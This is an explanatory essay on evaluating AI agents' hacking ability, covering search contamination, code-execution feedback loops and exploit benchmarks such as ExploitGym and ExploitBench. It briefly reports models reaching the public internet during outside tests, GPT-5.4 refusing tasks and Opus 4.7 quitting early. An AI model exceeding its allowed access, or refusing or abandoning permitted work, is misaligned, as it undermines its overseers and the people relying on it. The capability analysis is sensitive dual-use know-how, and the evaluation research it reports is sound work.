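Another option is to replace the live web with a fixed store of documents. CRAKEN, a 2025 agent by Shao and colleagues, retrieves information from a prepared knowledge base, as does the agent described earlier that solved 14 fewer tasks without its retrieved hints. Researchers can inspect a fixed store and remove solutions before the test, and everyone who repeats the experiment gets the same documents. However, this only measures how much well-chosen material helps. A fixed store has nothing on flaws disclosed after it was built, and the agent doesn't have to judge which search results are worth reading.

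OpenAI met the same problem when it began selling models that browse. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) uses CTFs as its example of how browsing can spoil a test. Some cases are obvious, as when a model takes the flag from a published solution. It is harder to classify cases where a model comes across part of a write-up, or the task's source code, without looking for a solution, or where it looks for the solution but finds only write-ups of other challenges. OpenAI does not count the last case as contamination. The company said it was working on blocking sites that contain answers, software to estimate how much browsing had affected the scores, and new tests whose answers had never been online.

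OpenAI calculated the most generous score for its models with browsing, counting even the attempts affected by contamination, and found that it was still below its threshold for "High" risk in cybersecurity. The score without contamination could not be higher, so this was enough for a decision about an early version of o3 in February 2025. The method doesn't work when the inflated score is above the threshold, because the evaluator then has to find out how much of it is real.

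Five months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) instead compared models on hacking exercises without browsing, "to prevent lookup-based solutions". On more than 100 public CTF tasks, ChatGPT Agent did about as well as o3 and o4-mini. This is a fair comparison of the models' skill, but according to the same document, ChatGPT Agent can always browse. The published scores therefore leave out a tool that every user of the product had, and they don't show how much it would have added.

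The card also reports results on PaperBench, a test outside security in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. OpenAI saw no improvement from browsing, even though the code for the papers was online, so having an answer on the web doesn't guarantee a higher score. This is probably because a flag is a short string that an agent can copy whole, while somebody else's research code has to run and produce the right results on a new machine, and a public exploit is more like the code than the flag.

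### When looking it up is a legitimate attack

Researchers are right to exclude the 63 cases in which the CTFusion agent copied a flag from the web. Copying a flag shows only that an agent can use a search engine, and it would not work against a real target such as a bank, which does not publish the contents of its database.

The 8 cases in which it used a write-up are different, because a write-up explains how to attack a particular system. A public exploit for a known vulnerability does the same. An attacker who finds one and gets it to run can break into a company that has not installed the fix, even if someone else wrote the exploit. Rohlf objected that the exploits in the 2024 GPT-4 experiment were already online. That is a good reason to doubt that the model invented its attacks, but a much weaker reason to think they would have failed on a real server.

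Whether a lookup spoils a test therefore depends on the situation the test is meant to represent. CAISI's definition of solution contamination covers information that an agent would not have in that situation. An agent attacking a recently disclosed flaw would realistically have search engines and any published exploits, while an agent attacking a zero-day would have search engines but no exploit to find.

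CAISI's old rules for its own version of CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up any additional information about the flaw. Its new guidance lets an agent download and study the target's source code, because human researchers often do that, but still forbids it to look up detailed analyses or exploit code. These rules are sensible for measuring whether a model can write an exploit. A real attacker would ignore them, though, so the score underestimates what the same model could do with the open web against any target that has a public exploit.

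AISI left internet access on in some of its cyber ranges so that agents could find their own tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. OpenAI explained this in an account of incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside tests. Such access can therefore expose other people's systems to the agent.

A better experiment could measure the different benefits of search separately. Researchers would generate a new flag for every run, so a copied flag would be wrong and the agent would have to carry out the attack even if it found a write-up. They would test the same agent without search, with search that hides write-ups, and with unrestricted search. The gain from adding the filtered search would be the value of reference material, and any further gain from unrestricted search would be the value of finding someone else's solution.

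For a known vulnerability with a public exploit, that last gain could be much larger than anything in the CTFusion data, where agents could usually copy the flag without carrying out the attack. It could also be small, if agents find a published exploit but can't get it working on the target machine.

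## What does compiling and running code add?

When *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) stopped a hacking agent from running code, its success rate on the Cybench exercises fell from 59% to 17.5%. That 41.5-point drop is much larger than the 11.5-point gain from search in CTFusion, which included copied answers. But compilers have been free for decades, so attackers already had them. The gain comes from how the model uses the errors it reads, and weaker models gained much less from the same tools.

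### The loop, stage by stage

An agent that can run code writes a program, builds it, runs it against a test copy of the target, reads the output, and revises the program. Each stage of this loop exposes a different kind of mistake. Milner and colleagues found that an agent's most common technique was writing and running a script, so much of its exploitation follows this loop.

Compiling a program immediately catches many of the calls that language models sometimes make to functions that don't exist. Models make the same kind of mistake with attack software. In tests of *APT-Agent* (2026), the agent called Metasploit exploit modules 53 times, and 16 of those calls were hallucinated. A correction step repaired 10 of the 16. The agent completed 59 of 70 attacks with this step and 50 without it.

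Running the program reveals wrong assumptions about the target, such as where a file is located, even when the code is valid. The Co-RedTeam system has a planning agent that keeps a list of steps and marks each one as planned, done or blocked. When a step fails, the planner marks it as blocked and adds a correction, such as a different file path. It also drops or changes any later steps that relied on the mistaken assumption.

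Testing an exploit on a real program catches false claims of success, because a model can describe a broken exploit as confidently as a working one. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hacking is unusually well suited to automatic checking, because an attacker who gains access or reads a hidden file has plainly succeeded. ExploitGym, a 2026 collection of exploit-writing tasks, automatically checks that the attacker's code ran, according to the survey by He and colleagues.

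### What a reliable check is worth

Suppose each exploit a model writes has a probability p of working, and the model makes k independent attempts. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of 20 exploits independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An attacker with a test copy of the target can run all 20 and keep one that works. Without a test copy, the attacker has to choose one blindly, and the chance of success stays near 10%, even though about two of the 20 probably work.

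The formula assumes that every attempt starts from scratch, but in the loop, the error from one attempt can help the model improve the next. If the chance of success starts at 10% and rises by 5 points with each attempt, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7), or about 68%, compared with 41% for five independent attempts at 10%. Running code therefore both identifies the attempts that worked and provides information that makes later attempts better.

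Wei and colleagues' experiments show both effects. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, which draws on a contest for high-school students. The model solved 58% in a single attempt. Repeated attempts raised the score, and it rose further when the model read its last failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. Using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to above 81%.

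The gains shrank as Wei and colleagues added attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, ten plain repetitions at 58% would have solved practically everything. But failures are correlated. An agent that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If every task had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would solve 88% of them. If half the tasks had a 20% chance and the other half had none, the average would still be 10%, but 20 attempts would solve only 49%, because more attempts don't help with the impossible half.

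An experiment with a stronger model shows how large this effect can be. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent three times on each of 30 web hacking tasks. Half of the 90 runs succeeded. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would be expected to solve about 26 tasks (87.5%) at least once. It solved 19. It succeeded all three times on 12 tasks and failed all three times on 11, compared with about four of each if the runs had been independent. Extra attempts made success more likely on the seven tasks it solved once or twice, but three attempts were not enough to solve the 11 it failed.

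Researchers usually avoid this error by estimating the benefit of repetition separately for each task. If an agent makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed, the estimated chance that k attempts include a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only failures. With 12 runs and 3 successes, pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%. Averaging this over the tasks gives a fair estimate even when some are impossible, whereas putting the average success rate into the simpler formula exaggerates what repetition can do.

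### Taking execution away

The Co-RedTeam experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of code execution. The researchers built an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and removed its components one at a time, including code execution and a set of reference documents on types of vulnerability. They tested the agent on Cybench and two collections based on flaws in real software. In BountyBench the agent has to exploit a flaw, and in CyberGym it has to produce an input that triggers one. The table also gives the same model's score when it just received the code and wrote an answer.

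| | Full agent | No reference documents | No execution | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 59.1% | 55.2% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| BountyBench, exploitation | 60.0% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| CyberGym | 31.5% | 30.2% | 14.3% | 8.3% |

Without code execution, the agent still had a planner, a code browser, reference documents and a memory of earlier tasks, but it scored barely higher on Cybench and BountyBench than the model alone. These components helped only when the agent could run code. For example, removing the memory from such an agent lowered its BountyBench score by 20 points.

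The Cybench result probably overstates the value of feedback, because an agent often has to run something just to get the flag. Taking execution away removes both the chance to learn from errors and the means of carrying out the attack. If a person ran the model's final answer, the attack could still be carried out, but the model would not have learned from its errors. CyberGym is a fairer test because its grader runs whatever input the agent submits. Losing execution still cut the score there by more than half, from 31.5% to 14.3%.

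The loop also takes time. The full agent averaged 362 seconds per Cybench task, compared with 50 for the model alone. The extra time matters little to an attacker working on a private copy of the target.

CTFAgent, the system from *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, had a smaller drop because the model could still run programs. When a basic command line replaced its interactive environment, its score on the 100 InterCode tasks fell only from 73 to 61, while a simple baseline agent solved 39. The model now received a remote server's reply only after the connection had closed, so it could no longer send one line, read the reply, and decide what to send next.

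The interactive environment also included hints about common mistakes and a better decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code. The 12 lost tasks therefore measure these three improvements together. The environment seems to help mainly with finding flaws, although CTFAgent's developers concluded that it helps mainly with exploiting them. By their own counts, the full system identified the right flaw in 82 tasks and solved 73 of them. With the basic command line, it identified the right flaw in 69 and solved 61. In both cases it solved almost nine in ten of the tasks where it identified the flaw, so most of the loss came from identifying fewer flaws. The decompiler is a likely reason, since flaws are easier to find in readable code.

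The full version of CTFAgent solved 18 of 200 harder tasks from NYU's collection. It solved 13 without the reference hints and 8 with the basic command line. The numbers are small and come from a single run per task, but they suggest that interaction mattered more than the hints on difficult tasks.

EnIGMA, one of the agents in CTFusion's live contests, uses the same idea. Its developers let the model keep a debugger or a server connection open while it decided what to do next. Their 2025 paper, *Interactive Tools Substantially Assist LM Agents in Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, states their conclusion in its title.

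### Guessing and testing in Project Naptime

An older experiment from Google compared feedback with repeated guessing. In early 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which included tests in which a model read the source code of a small program and had to supply an input that would break it. The model had to answer without running anything or writing out its reasoning. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

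Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a hypothesis, try it and revise it. They had built Project Naptime, a system that let a model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the target program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. The table shows average scores on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites other data in memory.

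| Model | Guessing, 1 attempt | Guessing, 20 attempts | Tools, 1 attempt | Tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with twenty guesses and 0.71 with one attempt of up to 16 steps, although the two methods require a similar number of replies from the model. None of the guesses earned more than partial credit, which a model could get by luck if the length of its input fell within a particular four-byte range. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further guessing.

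Code execution doesn't account for the whole gain, because Naptime also allowed the model to reason in writing before it answered. Adding a sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised its score in 20 attempts with tools from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Tools helped less with a harder set of memory flaws, where the model had to make a program crash. The researchers found that many of the programs crashed on certain ordinary characters, which had nothing to do with the intended flaw. An automatic check accepts any crash, so a model that keeps trying will find the easiest one. Removing this shortcut lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score with tools and 20 attempts from 0.76 to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with tools than without them when given one attempt, but much better when given 20.

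Glazunov and Brand believed that these systems needed substantial progress before they would affect the daily work of security researchers. The Firefox exploits from Claude Mythos Preview show that this judgement is out of date. But Glazunov and Brand's comparison of guessing with testing is still useful because it used the same models and the same programs for both.

### Anyone can install a compiler

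Code execution gives attackers no new software, because compilers, debuggers and test machines are already free. But if the software were what mattered, it would help a weak model about as much as a strong one. Co-RedTeam also tested a simple agent that comes with Cybench and learns from execution feedback, using three Gemini models.

| Model | Cybench, model alone | Cybench, with feedback | CyberGym, model alone | CyberGym, with feedback |
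|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3% | 18.2% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.6% | 31.8% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.5% | 47.8% | 12.1% | 21.5% |

On Cybench, the agent added 8 points to the weakest model's score and 29 to the strongest's. The gains on CyberGym were smaller, but stronger models again gained more. Stronger models also needed fewer rounds of exploitation. In the full Co-RedTeam system, Gemini 3 Pro reached its best score after about 13 rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro after about 17.

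Results also depended on the model in other experiments. In Project Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same debugger as GPT-4 Turbo but barely improved. With a shell and Python, GPT-4.1 solved 9 of Bouchari and colleagues' 30 web tasks, while GPT-5 solved 19. In a study described in He and colleagues' survey, each agent repeated one attack scenario 100 times, and success rates ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model.

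The logs show that models can waste feedback. One of Bouchari and colleagues' agents had found a way past a website's input filter by step 31 of 50 but never used it, and spent many of its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag. Wei and colleagues saw agents repeat the same command without making progress, and allowing more steps did not fix this. CTFAgent sometimes responded to a failed approach by writing about the significance of CTF competitions.

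Execution also helps less when the output reveals little about how a program works. *Capture the Flags* tested 13 model configurations on programs that had been rewritten without changing their behavior. The models solved 96% of the tasks when the rewrite only renamed things and added comments, but 28% when an obfuscation tool had scrambled the code, even though they could still run it. Some wrote scripts to undo the scrambling, with limited success.

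A free compiler provides no uplift on its own. An agent that can use one speeds up attackers who could already read an error message and fix an exploit. For attackers who couldn't, the model supplies the skill they needed to make much use of a compiler.

### A general coding agent does as well as a specialised one

Using the loop might still require expertise if someone had to build a special scaffold around the model. Bouchari and colleagues tested this by comparing their own scaffolds with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent. Their simplest scaffold was a single agent. They then added an evaluator, which could reject an action before the agent carried it out, and finally a planner, which explored the website and chose a strategy. They used 30 tasks from a benchmark by the security company XBOW, which has not published the solutions.

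Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, solved 19 tasks, as did each of the three scaffolds running on GPT-5. But the scaffolds had three runs at each task and needed only one to succeed, while usage limits allowed Claude Code only one run. The scaffolds averaged 15 to 18 solved tasks per run, so Claude Code did slightly better per attempt, though the difference could come from the model or from chance.

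Specialisation mainly made the attacks cheaper and more reliable. The scaffold with a planner cost $0.59 and took 24 steps per task, compared with $1.26 and 46 steps for Claude Code. Adding the evaluator and the planner raised the number of successful GPT-5 runs from 45 to 53 out of 90, but the number of tasks solved at least once stayed at 19.

Some attacks need more than a shell and a Python interpreter. The planner recognised the right type of vulnerability in 23 of the 30 tasks, and the agent exploited 19 of those. All three cross-site scripting tasks were among the failures. Neither the scaffolds nor Claude Code had a browser in which to run the planted script, so they couldn't carry out the attack or see whether it had worked. A developer could easily add a browser.

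In the other seven tasks, neither the scaffolds nor Claude Code recognised the flaw. Some were flaws in business logic, where the code runs as its programmers intended but the rules allow something they shouldn't, such as skipping a step in a purchase. These flaws produce no error message pointing to the problem. An agent can learn from feedback that its exploit is broken, but feedback helps much less if the agent has not thought of the right attack.

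### Turning a computing budget into exploits

A person could relay errors to a text-only model by hand, as PentestGPT's operators did. This would be tedious but possible for the 13 to 18 rounds that Co-RedTeam's agent usually needed. It would be impractical for the runs that the security researcher Sean Heelan carried out in January 2026, some of which used tens of millions of tokens.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. One of his agents had found the flaw, so there was no public exploit to look up. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios with different goals and protections. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four.

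The agents succeeded by reading the source code, using a debugger, and trial and error. Most of the scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. The hardest scenario required GPT-5.2 to write a file while several modern protections were active. The successful run took just over three hours and used 50 million tokens, which cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and estimated the true cost at closer to $150.

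As the scenarios became harder, Heelan could keep getting solutions by spending more tokens, and his budget ran out before the models' ability did. He predicts that the number of tokens a group can afford will soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. He calls this industrialisation and gives two conditions for it:

- The agent must be able to search for a solution without human help. It needs a suitable environment, the right tools, and a model good enough to make sensible decisions as it goes.
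- The agent must have a fast and accurate way to check its solution, again without a human.

Exploit development meets both conditions. In some scenarios, the exploit had to make QuickJS open a connection to another program. QuickJS can't normally do this, so a connection proved that the exploit had worked. This kind of check also makes the repeated-attempt formula useful. The condition about the model explains why GPT-3.5 could not have achieved the same results with a larger budget.

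QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript software in Chrome or Firefox, so the experiment doesn't show that the same budget would be enough for a major browser. The agents also used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do, and did not find new ways to defeat them in general.

A more serious limit is that many parts of a real attack can't be retried safely. An attacker can test an exploit privately on a copy of the software, but can't rehearse every move inside a company's network. Heelan points out that breaking in, spreading to other machines, staying hidden and stealing data all require some trial and error on the live system, where one wrong action can end the attack. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as an account that locks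 after several failed logins.

A small change to the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt still succeeds with probability p = 0.1, but each failure has a probability d = 0.2 of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of success is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = 0.1 / 0.28

or about 36%. On a private copy, 20 attempts would give 88%, and more would bring it close to certainty. Some attackers can avoid the problem by building their own copy of the target. That is easy with open-source software and much harder with a company's internal network.

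Heelan says his experiment reveals less about these later stages of an attack. As an indicator, he suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that fully automate running large production networks. That work has the same difficulty, because an agent that deletes the main database can't simply try again. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had sold agents to fully automate that work.

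## Can agents with these tools write exploits that nobody has published?

The strongest models can write such exploits, at least in tests. In 2026, agents with no access to search engines turned security patches and crashing inputs into working exploits for parts of Firefox, Windows and Linux. Two of the newest models also broke into a simulated company network whose designers had not planted a way in. Weaker models with the same tools mostly failed. Somebody may have already published exploits for some of these flaws, so memory may explain some of the results, but it can't explain all of them.

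When an agent breaks into a program that has a public exploit, it may have only copied the attack, which was Rohlf's objection to the GPT-4 experiment. Researchers can't prove that nobody has ever posted an exploit for a flaw, but they can make it unlikely that the agent has seen one by cutting off its web access and choosing flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The agent then has to rely on its training and on running code against a copy of the target.

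A new exploit can still use old methods. Professional exploit developers reuse published techniques for turning a memory error into control of a program, and so do the agents in these tests. If that counts as reproducing public work, then most human exploit developers do the same.

### What the agents started with

Most of the tests involve flaws that let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. Triggering such a flaw usually just crashes the program. To do more than that, the attacker has to control which data the flaw corrupts, use that control to read and write memory at chosen places, and then make the program run the attacker's own code. Researchers can adjust the difficulty by choosing how much of this work to do for the agent.

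*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well Anthropic's models could turn recent Firefox and Windows patches into exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger test, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, May 2026) tested nine models on 41 V8 flaws. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) covers Zero Energy, which is a simulated network rather than a set of flaws.

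| Test | What the agent had | What it did not have | Web access | Public exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | the patch, a severity rating, vulnerable and fixed versions | the developers' test for the fix, the advisory, the bug report | none | not stated |
| Windows | compiled code from before and after the patch, a list of the changes, the advisory | source code | none | not stated |
| ExploitGym | source code, a description, an input that triggers the flaw | the patch | package and build-tool sites only | for some Linux flaws |
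| ExploitBench | source code, a description, the patch | a separate triggering input | not stated | for at least some flaws |
| Zero Energy | a machine on the network and a goal | login details, a known route | none | not stated |

### From patch to exploit

A patch shows which lines the developers changed, and so roughly where the flaw is. Mozilla's source code is public, so anyone can read a Firefox fix before most users receive it. Xiao and colleagues took 18 fixes that shipped for Firefox's JavaScript engine in February and March 2026. They removed the test that came with each fix, because it could have shown the agent how to trigger the flaw. The agent had a shell and a text editor, so it could run code but not search the web.

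First, the agent had to find an input that crashed the vulnerable version of the engine but not the fixed one. With three attempts per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Claude Mythos Preview for 14. The agent then had to turn a successful crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file the engine's JavaScript code can't normally reach. The exploit also had to fail on the fixed version, which showed that it used the right flaw.

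The researchers ran a similar test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This was harder because Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the agent had to work from compiled programs and a rough reconstruction of the source. It began with an ordinary user account on a test machine and had to gain full control.

| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
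| Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws exploited, of 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws exploited, of 21 | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.8 at exploiting flaws, although the two models had the same tools and information and were close at triggering flaws. In several of its Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 managed to read and write kernel memory, but it never combined these abilities to take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When the researchers gave each model 50 attempts at every Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

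Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in both sets, but an attacker can choose which flaws to use. Any one of the eight Windows exploits would give full control of an unpatched machine to an attacker who could already run programs on it.

It matters little whether anyone had published exploits for the Windows flaws, because the agents had no internet connection and the flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. Xiao and colleagues do not say that the Firefox flaws also came after the training data, so the case that the agents did not recall those exploits from training is weaker.

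Neither set of exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine. An attacker using a malicious web page would normally also have to escape the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised page can do. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run code on the machine.

### Hours instead of weeks?

Xiao and colleagues contrast these results with how long attackers used to take. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking products, appeared after about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

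The human figures, though, run from the release of a patch to the appearance of an attack or a public exploit, so they include time when nobody was working on one. WannaCry is an especially poor comparison because its makers didn't have to work out an exploit from the patch. They used one from a leaked collection of tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. The figures for Mythos Preview come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and leave out the ten Firefox flaws the model never exploited. Nobody timed skilled people on the same patches, so the study can't show how many times faster the model is.

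The absolute times matter more to defenders than the ratio. The median Firefox fix in the study was public for 19 days before Mozilla released the version containing it. An attacker who had an exploit within a day would have had more than two weeks to use it. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and does not force a restart until day 11. That schedule is risky if exploits take hours to write instead of weeks.

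Microsoft also predicts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and had rated 14 of the 21 "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these 14. A crash is not an exploit, so most of the ratings could still be right, but the model did gain full control through one flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could now do this with "no specialized expertise". They did not test that claim, because security researchers prepared the targets, the reconstructed code and the checks, and no novices took part.

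### What a patch or a crash is worth

A patch saves an attacker much of the work of locating a flaw. Given the patch, each of the nine models in Lee and Brumley's main test ran the affected code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 40, though it triggered only five of them. Lee and Brumley regard getting the affected code to run as mostly a matter of reading the patch.

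CyberGym, one of the collections in the Co-RedTeam experiment, gives agents less information. Its tasks cover 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. The agent gets the source code and a description, and has to find an input that triggers the flaw. According to Lee and Brumley, the best score in the original CyberGym study was 20%, and Co-RedTeam later reached 31.5%. In ExploitBench, where agents get the patches, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of 41 flaws (66%) and Mythos Preview triggered 37.

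The models and targets also changed between these scores, so the gap doesn't isolate how much a patch helps. But it fits the 2024 experiment, in which GPT-4 did far worse without descriptions of the flaws to show it where to look.

Knowing how to trigger a flaw helps even more, but ExploitGym shows that turning a crash into an exploit is still hard. Wang and colleagues took its 520 flaws in ordinary programs mainly from CyberGym, which asks agents to find inputs that trigger flaws. They gave agents those inputs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited only 10 of the 520. In the Co-RedTeam study, a simple agent running on the older Gemini 3 Pro triggered 21.5% of the CyberGym flaws without being given a crashing input. The two tests used different scaffolds and samples, and some crashes can't lead to an exploit, but the difference suggests that finding a crash was not the model's main problem.

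Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym so that evaluators can include or leave out each piece of information separately. They report results only for the default combination, in which the agent gets the description and the triggering input but not the patch. Running the same model with every combination would give a much better estimate of what each piece of information adds.

### Like tools, different models

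ExploitGym scores vary far more between models than differences in tools seem to explain. Each agent had one two-hour attempt at each of the 898 flaws. For the main test, the researchers switched off the standard defences that make memory flaws harder to exploit. They then turned the defences back on and repeated the tasks each agent had solved.

| Model | Exploited the given flaw | Ran code through any flaw | Exploited the given flaw with defences on |
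|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, though both ran in Claude Code. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. GPT-5.5 exploited more than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.4, though both ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. The researchers supplied no specialised exploitation tools.

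The lower scores are partly due to models giving up early or refusing tasks. Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable, and it spent an average of only 14 minutes per task. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, even though the researchers had special access with the usual filters turned off.

Longer runs helped the stronger model far more than the weaker one. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16. The 127 is well below the 157 from the main two-hour test. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is a reason not to read too much into small gaps between models.

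The second column of the table counts every case in which an agent ran its own code on the target, even if it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Mythos Preview used a different flaw 69 times and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Usually the agent noticed an easier flaw near the original one. In a few cases, it decided the original was useless and looked for another by reading the source code or feeding the program many unusual inputs. These agents were finding flaws as well as exploiting them. However, some of the programs were old versions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may already have known about other flaws in them.

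A language model judged whether each exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5's judgments matched those of human experts in all 58 cases checked, and Claude's matched in 56. In the other two, Claude wrongly credited exploits of unrelated flaws. Only Claude judged the Mythos Preview results, so the score of 157 may be slightly too high.

### Turning the defences back on

The two standard defences that matter most here are address randomisation and the V8 sandbox. Address randomisation puts code and data in unpredictable places, so an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which addresses to target. The sandbox confines the damage when part of V8's memory is corrupted. With such defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked, as did 21 of GPT-5.5's 120. The main ExploitGym scores therefore greatly overstate how many of these flaws an agent could exploit on an up-to-date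 system. The remaining exploits still matter, because getting past these defences has been skilled work for decades.

ExploitBench tests V8 with the same defences as the version in Chrome. Lee and Brumley also recorded how far each attempt got, using 16 steps from running the patched code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 actions in each. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it in the main test.

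The other models failed at different points. Haiku 4.5 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, could trigger some flaws but could not make use of them. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other Claude models often gained some control over memory inside the sandbox but almost never escaped it. GPT-5.5 escaped using two flaws, but with one of them it could redirect the program and failed to run its own code.

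These failures don't seem to come from a lack of time, since the models stopped with widely varying numbers of actions left. Mythos Preview succeeded within the same limits, so the tasks were possible.

Lee and Brumley then tested whether their plain scaffold was holding the models back by replacing it with Codex CLI, the developer's own command-line tool, for GPT-5.5 only. The model gained some control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, up from 13. It also completed one exploit, up from none, for the flaw on which it had already come closest, but that difference could easily be chance. The clearest change was in cost, which fell from $51 to $10 per attempt.

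The researchers sent a message to agents that seemed stuck, were running out of actions or tried to stop early, with mixed results. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, and Mythos Preview completed 16 exploits instead of 18. These changes were all much smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview and the other models.

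The price is harder to compare with that of human work, but Google offers one reference point. It pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw on the version then in use, even if the flaw is already public. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. That is much less than Google's reward, though ExploitBench doesn't test whether the exploits would work on a live system whose exact version and memory layout are uncertain.

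### Could the models have remembered the exploits?

The ExploitBench flaws date from 2024 onwards, and some have published write-ups. Lee and Brumley told the models to ignore any prior knowledge of a flaw, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training.

The scoring catches copied exploits that use fixed memory addresses, because the addresses changed between rounds and an exploit had to work in all three to earn credit. The models submitted 429 programs with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. But a good published exploit works out its addresses each time it runs, so a model that remembered one could still have passed. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out. They report that in the more reliable attempts, agents read the patch, identified the flaw it fixed and built the attack from general techniques.

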